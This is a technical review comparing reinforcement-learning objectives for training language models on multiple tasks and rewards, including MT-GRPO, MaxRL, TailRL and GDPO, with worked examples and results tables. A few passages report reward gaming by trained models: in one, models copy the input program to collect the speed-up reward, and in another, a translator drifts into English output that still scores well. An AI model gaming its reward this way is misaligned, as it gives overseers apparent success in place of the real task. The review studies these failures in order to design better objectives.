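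Methods that protect the worst group in supervised learning usually give more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The GRPO loss can't be used this way because its value doesn't show how good the policy is. Ramesh and colleagues point out that it can be zero both when all the rollouts for a prompt are right and when all are wrong. In fact, ignoring the penalty for drifting from the reference model, the GRPO objective is zero at every success rate just before an update, because the advantages in any group sum to zero. MT-GRPO therefore measures performance by the rewards instead. The gradient of the GRPO objective still shows how to improve the policy, and on a fixed set of rollouts the objective rises when an update makes the better ones more likely.

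The improvement term also responds to interference. For a small step, Iₖ is proportional to the inner product of task k's gradient and the whole update. Iₖ is negative when the rest of the batch is making task k worse, so the task tends to gain weight even if its success rate is high, whereas weights based only on success rates would not reflect the interference.

### Making the weights count

Raising a task's weight may do little if most of its prompts give no gradient. In Ramesh and colleagues' runs, ARC (puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) had many more of these prompts than Zebra (logic puzzles). With the adaptive weights alone, ARC's weight averaged about 0.80, but ARC supplied only about 45% of the prompts that gave a gradient.

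The ratio-preserving sampler sets a target for the number of prompts from each task that give a gradient, and draws extra prompts from tasks where many give none. It multiplies each task's weight by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the task's recent prompts that gave no gradient, and caps this factor at 5. It draws three times as many prompts as the batch needs and discards those that give no gradient. If a task is still short of its target, the sampler draws again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

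Suppose that in a batch of 32, ARC has a weight of 0.5 and Zebra and Countdown have 0.25 each, and that 75% of ARC prompts, 25% of Zebra prompts and 50% of Countdown prompts give no gradient.

| | ARC | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the batch | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Drawn in proportion to weight | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Useful prompts among these | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Drawn by the ratio-preserving sampler | 68 | 11 | 17 |
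| Useful prompts among these | 17 | 8 | 8 |

Without the correction, 32 prompts chosen at random from the 42 useful ones would include about nine from ARC, slightly more than half its target. The sampler reaches all three targets in one round.

Ramesh and colleagues tested this part of the method by removing the ratio constraint while still discarding zero-gradient prompts and resampling. The algorithm raised ARC's average weight from 0.43 to 0.63 to compensate, but ARC's share of the batch fell from 0.43 to 0.36 and its accuracy from 64.8% to 62.4%. The sampler controls the number of useful prompts but not the size of their gradients, which Wu and colleagues found to differ widely between tasks with similar advantages.

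### Results on three tasks

The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter base model, on medium-difficulty versions of the three tasks. In Zebra, the model uses written clues to work out which properties belong to which entity. In ARC, it infers a rule from three examples of transformed strings and applies it to a new string. Training lasted 720 steps, with 32 prompts per batch and 72 rollouts per prompt.

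The main comparison was with GRPO and DAPO, a variant that discards zero-gradient prompts, draws replacements, and allows larger increases in the probability of a token. Both sampled the tasks equally. The final accuracies, including those from runs with only one of MT-GRPO's two components, were:

| Method | Weakest task | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
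| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Ratio-preserving sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |
| MT-GRPO, λ = 0.25 | 58.8% | – |

Ramesh and colleagues plot MT-GRPO's final average and describe it as competitive. On the weakest task, MT-GRPO scores 28.5 points higher than GRPO and 6.2 higher than DAPO. Most of the lead over GRPO does not come from worst-task weighting, since DAPO, which has no mechanism for protecting weak tasks, already scores 22.3 points higher than GRPO. Equalising the tasks' shares of useful prompts adds another 2.0 points, and adapting the weights adds the last 4.2.

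The run with equal weights is additive because no task's weight depends on how well the model performs that task. Like per-task normalisation, the sampler helps tasks with many zero-gradient prompts, whether the model is weak at those tasks or has already mastered them.

With 200 test puzzles per task, a score near 58% has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so a gain of 4.2 points is weak evidence by itself. GRPO's score on the weakest task also differs by 4.2 points between the ablation (30.3%) and a separate comparison at 80 hours, when its run finished (34.5%).

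Adaptive weights without the sampler had a clear cost. They raised the weakest task by 11.6 points over GRPO but lowered the average by 8.1. With both components, the average did not suffer in the comparison at equal running time:

| After 80 hours | Weakest task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 53.7% |
| DAPO | 43.2% | 59.4% |
| MT-GRPO, λ = 0.2 | 53.6% | 60.6% |

Comparing the methods at equal training time is fairer than comparing them at equal numbers of steps, because resampling takes time. An MT-GRPO step took 727 seconds on average and a DAPO step took 659. At those speeds, 720 steps take about 145 hours with MT-GRPO and 132 with DAPO, compared with 80 for GRPO. At equal time, MT-GRPO leads GRPO by 19 points and DAPO by 10 on the weakest task.

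Ramesh and colleagues also report that MT-GRPO needed half as many steps to reach 50% on the weakest task, and took 38.6 hours against 98.0 for DAPO. They attribute the speed to how the task weights changed. Zebra was ahead of Countdown at first, but the order reversed after about 50 steps, and MT-GRPO then shifted weight from Countdown to Zebra. DAPO kept emphasising Countdown after the model was already good at it, and gained little more there. The explanation is reasonable, but timing the run with equal weights and the ratio-preserving sampler would show how much of the speed came from the sampler.

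### More tasks and larger models

The second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, nine tasks in all, with eight rollouts per prompt. At λ = 1.2, MT-GRPO reached 46.3% on the weakest task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. This time, as Ramesh and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 1.2, accuracy on the weakest task rose but average accuracy fell. These runs all used the same sampler, so the trend is better evidence for an effect of the weights than the 4.2 points in the first experiment.

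Compared with DAPO, low values of λ reduced accuracy on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones, which usually improve more slowly and so received more weight. The average percentage change per task was highest at λ = 0.1. At high values of λ, the gains were concentrated on the hard Zebra puzzles, the weakest of the nine tasks.

The filter in this experiment was also more lenient, keeping even prompts whose rollouts differed only in formatting. Those prompts could fill places intended for a weak task while teaching the model only about format.

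A simpler way to stop the weights collapsing is to leave out the improvement term and pull every ξₖ towards zero, which makes the weights more equal. With three tasks, this did about as well as the full method on the weakest task and better on average, mainly because of Countdown, though it did worse on ARC. With nine tasks, a moderate pull beat the baselines on the weakest task but not MT-GRPO at λ = 0.9 or 1.2, and a strong pull did worse than DAPO. The improvement term therefore seems more useful with many tasks than with three.

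Ramesh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps on competition mathematics, ARC, and chemistry and physics questions. The weakest task reached 37.6% at λ = 0.2 and 33.1% at λ = 0.05, compared with 25.0% with DAPO and 15.0% with GRPO. The lead over DAPO is twice as large as in the experiments with puzzles alone, but they give no separate result for the sampler.

There is also some evidence that training is more stable with MT-GRPO. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct was trained on questions from four sciences, several baselines peaked on their weakest science and then declined, while MT-GRPO did not decline and reached 45.8% on its weakest science. The comparison uses each method's best step for the weakest science, which excludes the baselines' later decline but makes every method look somewhat better than it would at a step chosen in advance.

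Training on the puzzle families one after another, for 240 steps each, did worse on the weakest task than MT-GRPO, and accuracy on earlier families fell after the switch. CST changes task after one to four updates, which gives the model much less time to forget, so its results do not conflict with this finding.

### When the weakest task cannot be learned

A worst-task objective can waste a whole training run if the model cannot learn one of the tasks. The minimum score never rises, and the objective keeps all its weight on that task while the model could be improving at others.

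Ramesh and colleagues use the improvement term to keep training from collapsing onto one task. The term lets a weak task lose weight while it is improving. But if the task is unlearnable, the term makes training concentrate on it even more, because a task that never improves scores lower than an improving task with the same reward and so gains weight.

The sampler limits the effect on the gradient, since prompts that the model always fails never enter the batch, but these prompts still use up rollouts. If an unlearnable task had 80% of the weight, and half the prompts of the other tasks gave no gradient, about 91% of the prompts in the first draw would come from the unlearnable task. Most prompts in later draws would too, because the task would still be short of its target. Ramesh and colleagues' puzzle experiments do not test this case. In the nine-task run at λ = 1.2, the model solved at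 least 46% of the test puzzles in every task.

Corrado and colleagues measure a task's weakness by its distance from a target instead of by its reward. Their algorithm, DRATS, computes each task's gap g, which is its shortfall from its target return, scaled to between 0 and 1. It aims for sampling probabilities proportional to exp(ηg), where η controls how strongly sampling favors larger gaps, and adds a minimum probability for every task. Before applying the minimum, gaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with η = 2 give probabilities of 12%, 27% and 61%. On simulated robot tasks, DRATS learned from less data than other ways of choosing tasks and achieved higher returns on the worst task.

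Setting a target for each task can solve the problem if someone knows what is achievable. A task that has reached a modest target has no gap left to close, so it loses priority even if its reward is lower than the others'. When the achievable return is unknown, Corrado and colleagues use the best return so far as the target. An agent stuck at a low return then appears to be almost at its target, and the task may be neglected. To avoid this, on tasks where success is defined, they start with the highest conceivable return as the target and switch to the best observed return once the agent succeeds at, for example, half its attempts. An impossible task would never reach that success rate, so it would keep its high priority indefinitely.

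### Sampling the task that is learning fastest

The opposite policy is to train on whatever is improving. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, rate each task by

u = (1 + progress) × (average absolute advantage).

Progress is the slope of the task's reward over the last 16 steps, divided by the sum of the absolute slopes of all the tasks. PAC keeps an estimate of u for each task, along with its uncertainty. For each place in the batch, it draws a random value from each task's estimate and picks the task with the highest value, so tasks with uncertain estimates still get some attempts.

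Two tasks can have the same success rate of 0.2 and the same average advantage while one is improving and the other is flat. If these are the only tasks, the improving one has a progress of 1 and the flat one 0, so PAC rates the improving task twice as high. MT-GRPO would give more weight to the flat one. A task that the model always fails has an average advantage of zero, so PAC soon gives it little training, even if the model could learn it after more attempts.

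PAC improved average performance, but its effect on the weakest task varied between models. Yu and colleagues trained on the same nine kinds of puzzle as Ramesh and colleagues, tested on an even harder level, and averaged the results of three runs. With Qwen2.5-3B, the lowest of the three family scores was 27.1% under PAC and 22.9% under uniform sampling. With Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest score was 29.6% under PAC and 29.4% under uniform sampling, although PAC raised the average from 33.1% to 36.9%.

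On a mixture of mathematics, code and logic puzzles, almost all the benefit went to the strongest domain (scores in %, for Qwen2.5-7B):

| Sampling | Mathematics | Code | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 45.0 | 21.7 | 64.0 | 43.5 |
| PAC | 44.6 | 21.8 | 88.8 | 51.7 |

Logic made up about 60% of the prompts between steps 51 and 200, then about a quarter once its reward levelled off. The product of the three scores rose by 38%, while their minimum hardly changed. PAC could therefore be judged a success or a failure at improving joint performance, depending on the conjunctive measure used.

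Yu and colleagues credit the progress term with most of PAC's benefit, because the average was 47.2% without it. The five benchmark scores from that run are identical to those of SEC, an older method that samples tasks by absolute advantage alone and uses a different selection rule from PAC's. If both sets of scores come from one run, that run differs from PAC in its selection rule as well as in lacking the progress term.

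Corrado and colleagues object that methods based on learning progress usually favour easy tasks first and rely on the skills transferring to hard ones. Without transfer, the tasks that need the most training get the least. A flat reward curve can mean that a task has had too little training or that no amount would help, and neither PAC's progress term nor MT-GRPO's improvement term distinguishes the two. A direct test would be to give a stalled task a larger share of the batch temporarily, then return it to a small share if its reward stays flat.

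## Maximising the logarithm of success

MT-GRPO and PAC both track the model's performance on each task and adjust the batch accordingly. MaxRL, introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026), maximises the average logarithm of the success rate over prompts instead of the average success rate. It also shifts training towards what the model does badly, but it works prompt by prompt and needs only a one-line change to the advantages.

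### One attempt at every prompt

As with tasks, maximising the average logarithm of the prompts' success rates maximises the product of those rates. If the model makes one independent attempt at each prompt, that product is the probability that every attempt succeeds.

If a model has a success rate of 0.9 on each of 100 prompts, its chance of solving them all in one attempt each is about 1 in 38,000. If its success rate on one prompt falls to 0.45, that chance halves, while the average success rate drops by less than half a percentage point.

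Tajwar and colleagues present MaxRL as maximum likelihood, the principle behind most supervised learning. They treat "the answer is correct" as the observed data and make that data as probable as possible. They do not present MaxRL as a conjunctive objective, but that reading follows from the algebra, since the likelihood of independent observations is the product of their probabilities. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, prove a related property for a family of objectives that includes MaxRL. Among sets of success rates with the same average, more even rates give a better objective value.

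### Why the number of rollouts changes the objective

The logarithm has the expansion

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

Here (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts at the prompt all fail. One minus that probability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Differentiating gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The first term is the plain policy gradient. Since ∇pass@k equals k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹∇p, the factor of k cancels the 1/k coefficient in each term. The weight on ∇p is therefore 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which sums to 1/p. At a success rate of 0.9, the first two terms contribute nearly all of the weight (1.1 out of 1.11). At 0.1 they contribute only 1.9 out of 10, so the extra emphasis on a hard prompt comes mostly from the later terms.

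MaxRL estimates these terms together. If s is ∇log π of a rollout and r is its reward, 1 or 0, the policy gradient is ∇p = E[r s]. Dividing it by p gives the average of s over successful rollouts. The trainer can therefore sample N rollouts and average s over the K that succeeded. The plain policy gradient sums s over the same K rollouts but divides by N.

When K is zero there is nothing to average, and the estimate is zero. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected estimate is

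[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] × ∇p / p = [1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹] ∇p.

This is the expansion cut off after N terms, where N is the number of rollouts. With one rollout, MaxRL is the plain policy gradient, and its objective approaches the logarithm as N grows. In most methods extra rollouts only reduce noise, but here they also change the objective.

The practical version subtracts the average of s over all the rollouts, which reduces noise, and skips prompts with no success. Skipping them costs one term, so N rollouts give N − 1 terms. The advantage becomes

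Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (mean of the group's rewards),

with the mean in the denominator where GRPO has the standard deviation. A lone success among eight rollouts gets +7 and each failure −1, compared with GRPO's +2.65 and −0.38. If seven of the eight succeed, each success gets +0.14 and the failure −1, compared with +0.38 and −2.65. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that MaxRL multiplies the contrast between right and wrong answers by the share of rollouts that failed, where GRPO multiplies it by the rewards' standard deviation.

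### The weights compared

The table gives the expected weight on ∇p for one prompt. The columns for eight rollouts account for the groups that give no gradient.

| Success rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, 8 rollouts | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, 8 rollouts | MaxRL, 16 rollouts | MaxRL, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
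| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.6 | 10 | 6.8 | 14 | 100 |

With eight rollouts, MaxRL gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 only 4.7 times the weight of one with a success rate of 0.9, about half the ratio under the full logarithm. With the same eight rollouts, a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 gets about 7% of the weight it would get under the full logarithm.

*SERA* (2026) points out that this shortfall differs between prompts and so can change the batch gradient's direction as well as its length. To counter this, it gives more rollouts to prompts with low success rates and fewer to the rest, keeping the total the same.

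### Rare successes and missing ones

MaxRL amplifies rare successes, but it learns nothing from a group that has none. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.01, that is 85% of groups of 16.

If the trainer kept the subtracted average for groups in which every answer fails, the update would make those answers less likely, which on average would raise the success rate slightly. But Tajwar and colleagues found that dropping these groups worked better.

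The cut-off protects MaxRL from impossible prompts. The full logarithm is minus infinity if any prompt has a success rate of zero, however well the model does on the others. With 16 rollouts, the truncated version gives such a prompt a fixed score of about −3.3 and no gradient, so the rollouts on that prompt are wasted but the model can still learn from the others.

The model can also start to succeed on a prompt because training on other prompts has improved it. In the language-model runs, MaxRL produced at least one correct rollout on a larger share of the training prompts than GRPO did, and the gap persisted as training went on.

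### Results on mazes and mathematics

Tajwar and colleagues began with a case where they could compute the logarithm exactly. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for sampling the right label. Maximum likelihood is then ordinary supervised training. The untrained network guesses right about once in a thousand, and the plain policy gradient hardly improved on that. MaxRL came close to supervised training when it had 1,024 or more rollouts per image, while GRPO improved but did less well.

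They then trained a 3-million-parameter transformer to find paths through mazes, and the language model SmolLM2-360M-Instruct to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The mathematics run made 50 passes through the training set. Both runs used 128 rollouts per prompt. PKPO, one of the baselines, directly maximises pass@k for a chosen k, here 16.

| Training run | Method | pass@1 | pass@k for large k |
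|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% (k = 256) |
| Mazes | PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| Mazes | MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 29.3% | 48.8% (k = 1,024) |
| GSM8K | PKPO | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| GSM8K | MaxRL | 33.2% | 83.4% |

Pass@1 averaged over prompts is the additive objective, so MaxRL beat GRPO at GRPO's own goal, by 45 points on the mazes and 4 on GSM8K. A difference in goals cannot explain this, so the logarithm must have improved the course of training. Part of the reason may be that GRPO stopped exploring. On GSM8K it pushed the success rates of most prompts to 0 or 1, while under MaxRL the rates stayed spread out, which left more prompts that the model could still learn from.

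The larger runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 rollouts per prompt. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO at pass@1. It had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight comparisons. At best, it needed about a twentieth as many samples as GRPO to reach the same pass@k.

With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the 4B model solved 27 at least once after MaxRL and 23 after GRPO. The untrained model also solved 23. The MaxRL model solved three problems that neither other model solved, but it succeeded in only 15 of more than 12,000 attempts at them, so those gains hardly matter to a user who samples one answer.

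Zhang and colleagues got a less favourable result for MaxRL when they used it as a baseline for their own method, MMPO. They trained the same two Qwen3 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. With the 4B model, MaxRL averaged 43.5%, GRPO 45.0% and MMPO 47.6%. With the 1.7B model, MaxRL and GRPO were almost equal, at 33.8% and 33.9%.

MMPO also favours hard prompts, so this is not good evidence against favouring them. Its formula gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 6.6 times the weight of one at 0.9, a larger ratio than MaxRL gives with eight rollouts. The gap more likely comes from the small amount of data per update. Zhang and colleagues used 16 problems with eight rollouts each, or 128 rollouts per step, whereas Tajwar and colleagues used 4,096. Raising the rollouts per problem to 16 did not close the gap, but the batch was still small. The 1.5-point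 difference could also come from chance variation between training runs.

### The cost in noise

When rare successes get a large weight, a few rollouts can determine much of an update. In the one-parameter policy used earlier, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 and eight rollouts gives a MaxRL update with a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.41, compared with 0.21 and 0.19 for GRPO. The noise relative to the signal is about the same, so MaxRL does not make the hard prompt's update less reliable, but it does give that noisy update a larger share of the batch update.

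Tajwar and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient relative to its squared length on images, mazes and GSM8K. This ratio fell as the number of rollouts rose for MaxRL, GRPO and the plain policy gradient. They also saw maze runs collapse when both the batch and the number of rollouts per prompt were small (four rollouts, for example). They suspected gradient noise but did not say the problem was specific to MaxRL, so the collapses do not show that the 1/p weight is unstable.

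*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) makes the strength of the weighting adjustable. The weight is p^(−γ), so γ = 0 gives the plain policy gradient, γ = 1 gives the logarithm, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. Kim and colleagues describe the same range of objectives, with γ = 1 − q.

Zheng derives an unbiased estimator for a truncated version of each objective. The estimator multiplies the average of s over successful rollouts by a factor that depends on how many succeeded. For a group with one success in 32, the factor is 1/32 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 16.5 at γ = 2. If every rollout succeeds, the factor is 1 in all three cases. Above γ = 1, groups with the fewest successes therefore produce the largest updates, and according to Zheng's variance formula, the noise grows fastest for prompts with low success rates.

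Zheng also argues for comparing objectives at the same length of update, since a larger weight can look better just because it makes the step bigger. Equal weights then give the largest immediate gain in average success rate, because they follow that average's gradient. Any advantage of MaxRL at pass@1 therefore has to build up over many steps. This fits the GSM8K runs, in which GRPO peaked after about 10 passes through the data and MaxRL overtook it after about 30.

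Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the measure of success, the prompts and the noise, and may be less than 1. Zheng supports this with derivations and stylised examples, not training runs.

### Rewards between 0 and 1

MaxRL's derivation assumes that an answer is either right or wrong. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards. Its method, TailRL, treats every reward level τ between 0 and 1 as a separate test, which a rollout passes if its reward exceeds τ. TailRL maximises the average over τ of the logarithm of the probability of passing. With binary rewards all the tests are the same, so TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

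The researchers themselves interpret TailRL's objective as conjunctive. They describe an audit that assigns a separate rollout to each reward level and passes only if every rollout clears its own level. The probability of passing is a product, and TailRL maximises the logarithm of that product, scaled by the number of levels. The conjunction is over levels of quality on one prompt, not over different tasks.

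To compute the update, TailRL splits the credit for each reward level equally among the rollouts that exceed it. If four rollouts earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, it splits the first 0.2 of credit among all four, splits the next 0.3 among the top three, and gives the last 0.5 to the best one. The resulting weights are 0.05, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.65, and TailRL then subtracts their mean from each.

Graded rewards help when no rollout has fully succeeded, because failed rollouts can still earn partial credit. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained maze-solving models that initially found a shortest path between 0.01% and 1% of the time. At the lowest rate, about one in 600 groups of 16 rollouts contains a full success. TailRL learned reliably from the weakest starting models, but GRPO and the plain policy gradient did not. All three received the same partial credit, so partial credit alone was not enough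 for reliable learning. The differences between the methods were smaller when the starting model was better.

The clearest result came from training Qwen3-1.7B to make C++ programs faster. The reward was 0 for a wrong program and the speed-up for a correct one, so copying the input gave a reward of 1. The models trained with GRPO and the plain policy gradient learned to copy. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward stayed just below 1. TailRL reached an average reward of 2.92, again beating the additive methods on the objective they maximise.

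TailRL improved the overall score on a task that requires programs to be both correct and fast, but a smaller share of its programs were correct because it kept trying risky rewrites. The logarithm applies to levels of the combined reward, so it does not protect correctness separately.

### A product over prompts is not a product over tasks

MaxRL takes the logarithm of each prompt's success rate. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the success rates, so in a mixture of 900 mathematics prompts and 100 games prompts, mathematics supplies 900 of the 1,000 factors. A sum of the success rates is biased towards mathematics in the same way, and sampling the tasks equally removes the bias from both objectives.

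Even with equal sampling, MaxRL's objective is not a product over tasks. Suppose a mathematics task has two prompts with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and a games task has two prompts at 0.3. In the limit, MaxRL gives the mathematics prompts weights of 1.1 and 10, an average of 5.6, and gives each games prompt a weight of 3.3. Mathematics receives more weight despite its higher average success rate (0.5 against 0.3) because its success is uneven across prompts.

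To maximise a product over tasks, a trainer would take the logarithm of each task's average success rate. Every mathematics prompt would then get a weight of 2 and every games prompt a weight of 3.3. The trainer could subtract each prompt's mean reward as usual, then divide by the mean reward of all the task's rollouts in the batch, which would be much less noisy than a mean from eight or sixteen rollouts. Prompts with no success would still contribute nothing.

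None of the experiments with MaxRL or TailRL tests balance between tasks, because each run trained on a single kind of problem. The nearest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who found that success rates were more even across mathematics problems after MMPO than after GRPO, but this involved a different method and problems from only one subject. A direct test would train on a mixture of tasks, such as Ramesh and colleagues' puzzles, with equal sampling, and compare three objectives: the sum, the logarithm for each prompt, and the logarithm for each task.

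## Several rewards on one answer: sums and gates

When tasks have separate prompts, a failed answer to one prompt gets no credit for success on another. But developers also score single answers on several criteria, such as correctness, format and length. If the trainer adds these scores, a short wrong answer can earn as much as a long right one, and the model can raise its reward by improving whichever score is easiest to improve. Lyu and colleagues' complaint that a sum works like an "OR" applies much better here than to mixed training.

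### Normalising each reward before adding

Ordinary GRPO adds up each answer's rewards and compares the totals within the group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *GDPO* that this can give different outcomes the same advantage. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two binary rewards, and the first answer earns neither. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the pair of advantages is the same whether the second answer earns one reward or both.

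GDPO standardises each reward within the group and adds the results, so earning both rewards gives twice the advantage of earning one. Finally, it divides all the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch, which keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this step only changes their scale.

A group of four answers shows what the change does when the rewards compete. In the last column, the length reward counts only if the answer is right.

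| Answer | Right | Short | Total | GRPO | GDPO, before the last step | GRPO, length counts only if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 | +1.73 |
| B | no | yes | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| C | no | yes | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

GRPO treats the right answer and the two short wrong ones, B and C, as equally good. GDPO puts the right answer ahead, but only because being right is rarer than being short in this group. If being short were rarer, GDPO would favour a short wrong answer. Both methods also make B and C more likely, although they are wrong. Only the conditional length reward avoids this here.

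GDPO does not always separate different outcomes, either. If three answers each earn one of two rewards, two of them the first reward and one the second, GDPO with equal weights gives all three an advantage of zero. The second reward is always one minus the first in this group, so the two sets of standardised scores cancel exactly. Liu and colleagues give this same example but write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages.

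Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed the same normalisation in *MO-GRPO*, for a different reason. They prove that GRPO's advantages correlate most with the rewards that vary most. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between the advantage and one reward is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. Normalising each of K uncorrelated rewards before summing them makes every correlation 1/√K.

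They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one score for readability and one for accuracy. Under GRPO the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In the example they print, its English output scores 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while the Japanese output from their method scores 0.40 and 0.69. The English output has the higher sum, product and minimum, so a conjunctive objective would have preferred it too. The fault is that text in the wrong language received 0.57 for accuracy.

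### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO was better by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct formatting.

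GRPO without its division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy, but none of its outputs had the correct format. Without the division, the advantages in groups whose answers differed only in format may have been too small to matter compared with those in groups where correctness varied.

In mathematics, the models were rewarded for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models with both GRPO and GDPO and tested each on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in 4, and in all 15 fewer of its answers exceeded the limit. It also seemed more stable. With the smallest model, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO.

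But GDPO still adds the rewards, and training still favored the easy one at first. Under both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. All three models finished training less accurate on AIME 2024, the hardest benchmark, than they had started, with either method.

The first coding runs used two rewards, the share of tests a program passes and a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn. GDPO's test pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks, with about the same share of overlong answers. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for programs that run without errors, the two methods' pass rates were about equal, but GDPO had fewer overlong answers and fewer errors.

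### A length reward that only right answers can earn

The obvious way to protect correctness is to lower the weight on length. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that cutting this weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint. They then used a gated reward, which paid for a short answer only if it was also correct. These are the results on AIME 2024:

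| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate is a partial conjunction because the highest reward requires an answer that is both right and short, but a right answer that is long still earns some reward. With the gate, correctness dipped only slightly early in training, and GDPO finished above the untrained model's accuracy. Gains were smaller on three of the other four benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the fourth.

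It is less clear whether the gate improved joint performance, because Liu and colleagues do not report the share of answers that were both correct and within the length limit. For GDPO with separate rewards, that share must be between 52.9% and 53.1%, since so few answers were too long. With the gate, it could be from 45.4%, if every overlong answer was correct, to 57.7%, if none was. Some overlong answers may be correct, since hard problems tend to need long solutions, but a model that writes thousands of tokens may also be failing to find a solution.

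### Why one reward can fall while the total rises

The early drop in correctness belongs to a wider pattern that Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call cross-objective interference: training improves some objectives while others get worse. They explain it with covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. In an idealised small update that adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, the expected value of reward m changes by approximately

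η × (average over prompts of Cov(rₘ, s)),

where η is the step size and s is the combined score. If answers with a high combined score tend to have a low value of rₘ, that reward falls.

A reward's covariance with a weighted sum is its own variance times its weight, plus its weighted covariances with the other rewards. Suppose 40% of the answers to a prompt are correct, 80% are short and 20% are both. The variance of correctness is 0.24 and its covariance with shortness is −0.12. If both rewards have a weight of 1, the covariance of correctness with the sum is +0.12, so correctness rises. If the weight on shortness is raised to 3, that covariance becomes −0.12 and correctness falls.

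Two binary rewards with equal weights can never give a negative total for a single prompt, whatever the percentages, so something the formula leaves out must have caused the drop in Liu and colleagues' two-reward runs. A likely candidate is the effect of one prompt on another. When all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, only length distinguishes them, so the update makes the model write less. If the model then also writes less on problems that need long reasoning, correctness suffers there. A gated length reward gives no signal when every answer is wrong, which would explain why the gate prevented most of the drop.

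Lu and Jiang's experiments also suggest that the covariance explains only some declines. In their runs on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on about 42% of prompts and ended slightly lower than it began. But when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on mathematics for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, accuracy fell from a peak of about 50% to 36%, even though its covariance was almost never negative. They acknowledge the mismatch and note that the law describes only a single step.

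Most of the fall in accuracy came from training on several objectives together. When Lu and Jiang trained the same model on accuracy alone, it finished at 53.5% and lost 5.9 points from its peak, compared with 14.1 points under the plain sum.

### Nine other ways to combine the rewards

Lu and Jiang tested nine established methods on mathematics, five that combine the rewards and four that combine the gradients. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. Including their own method, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used the plain sum on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

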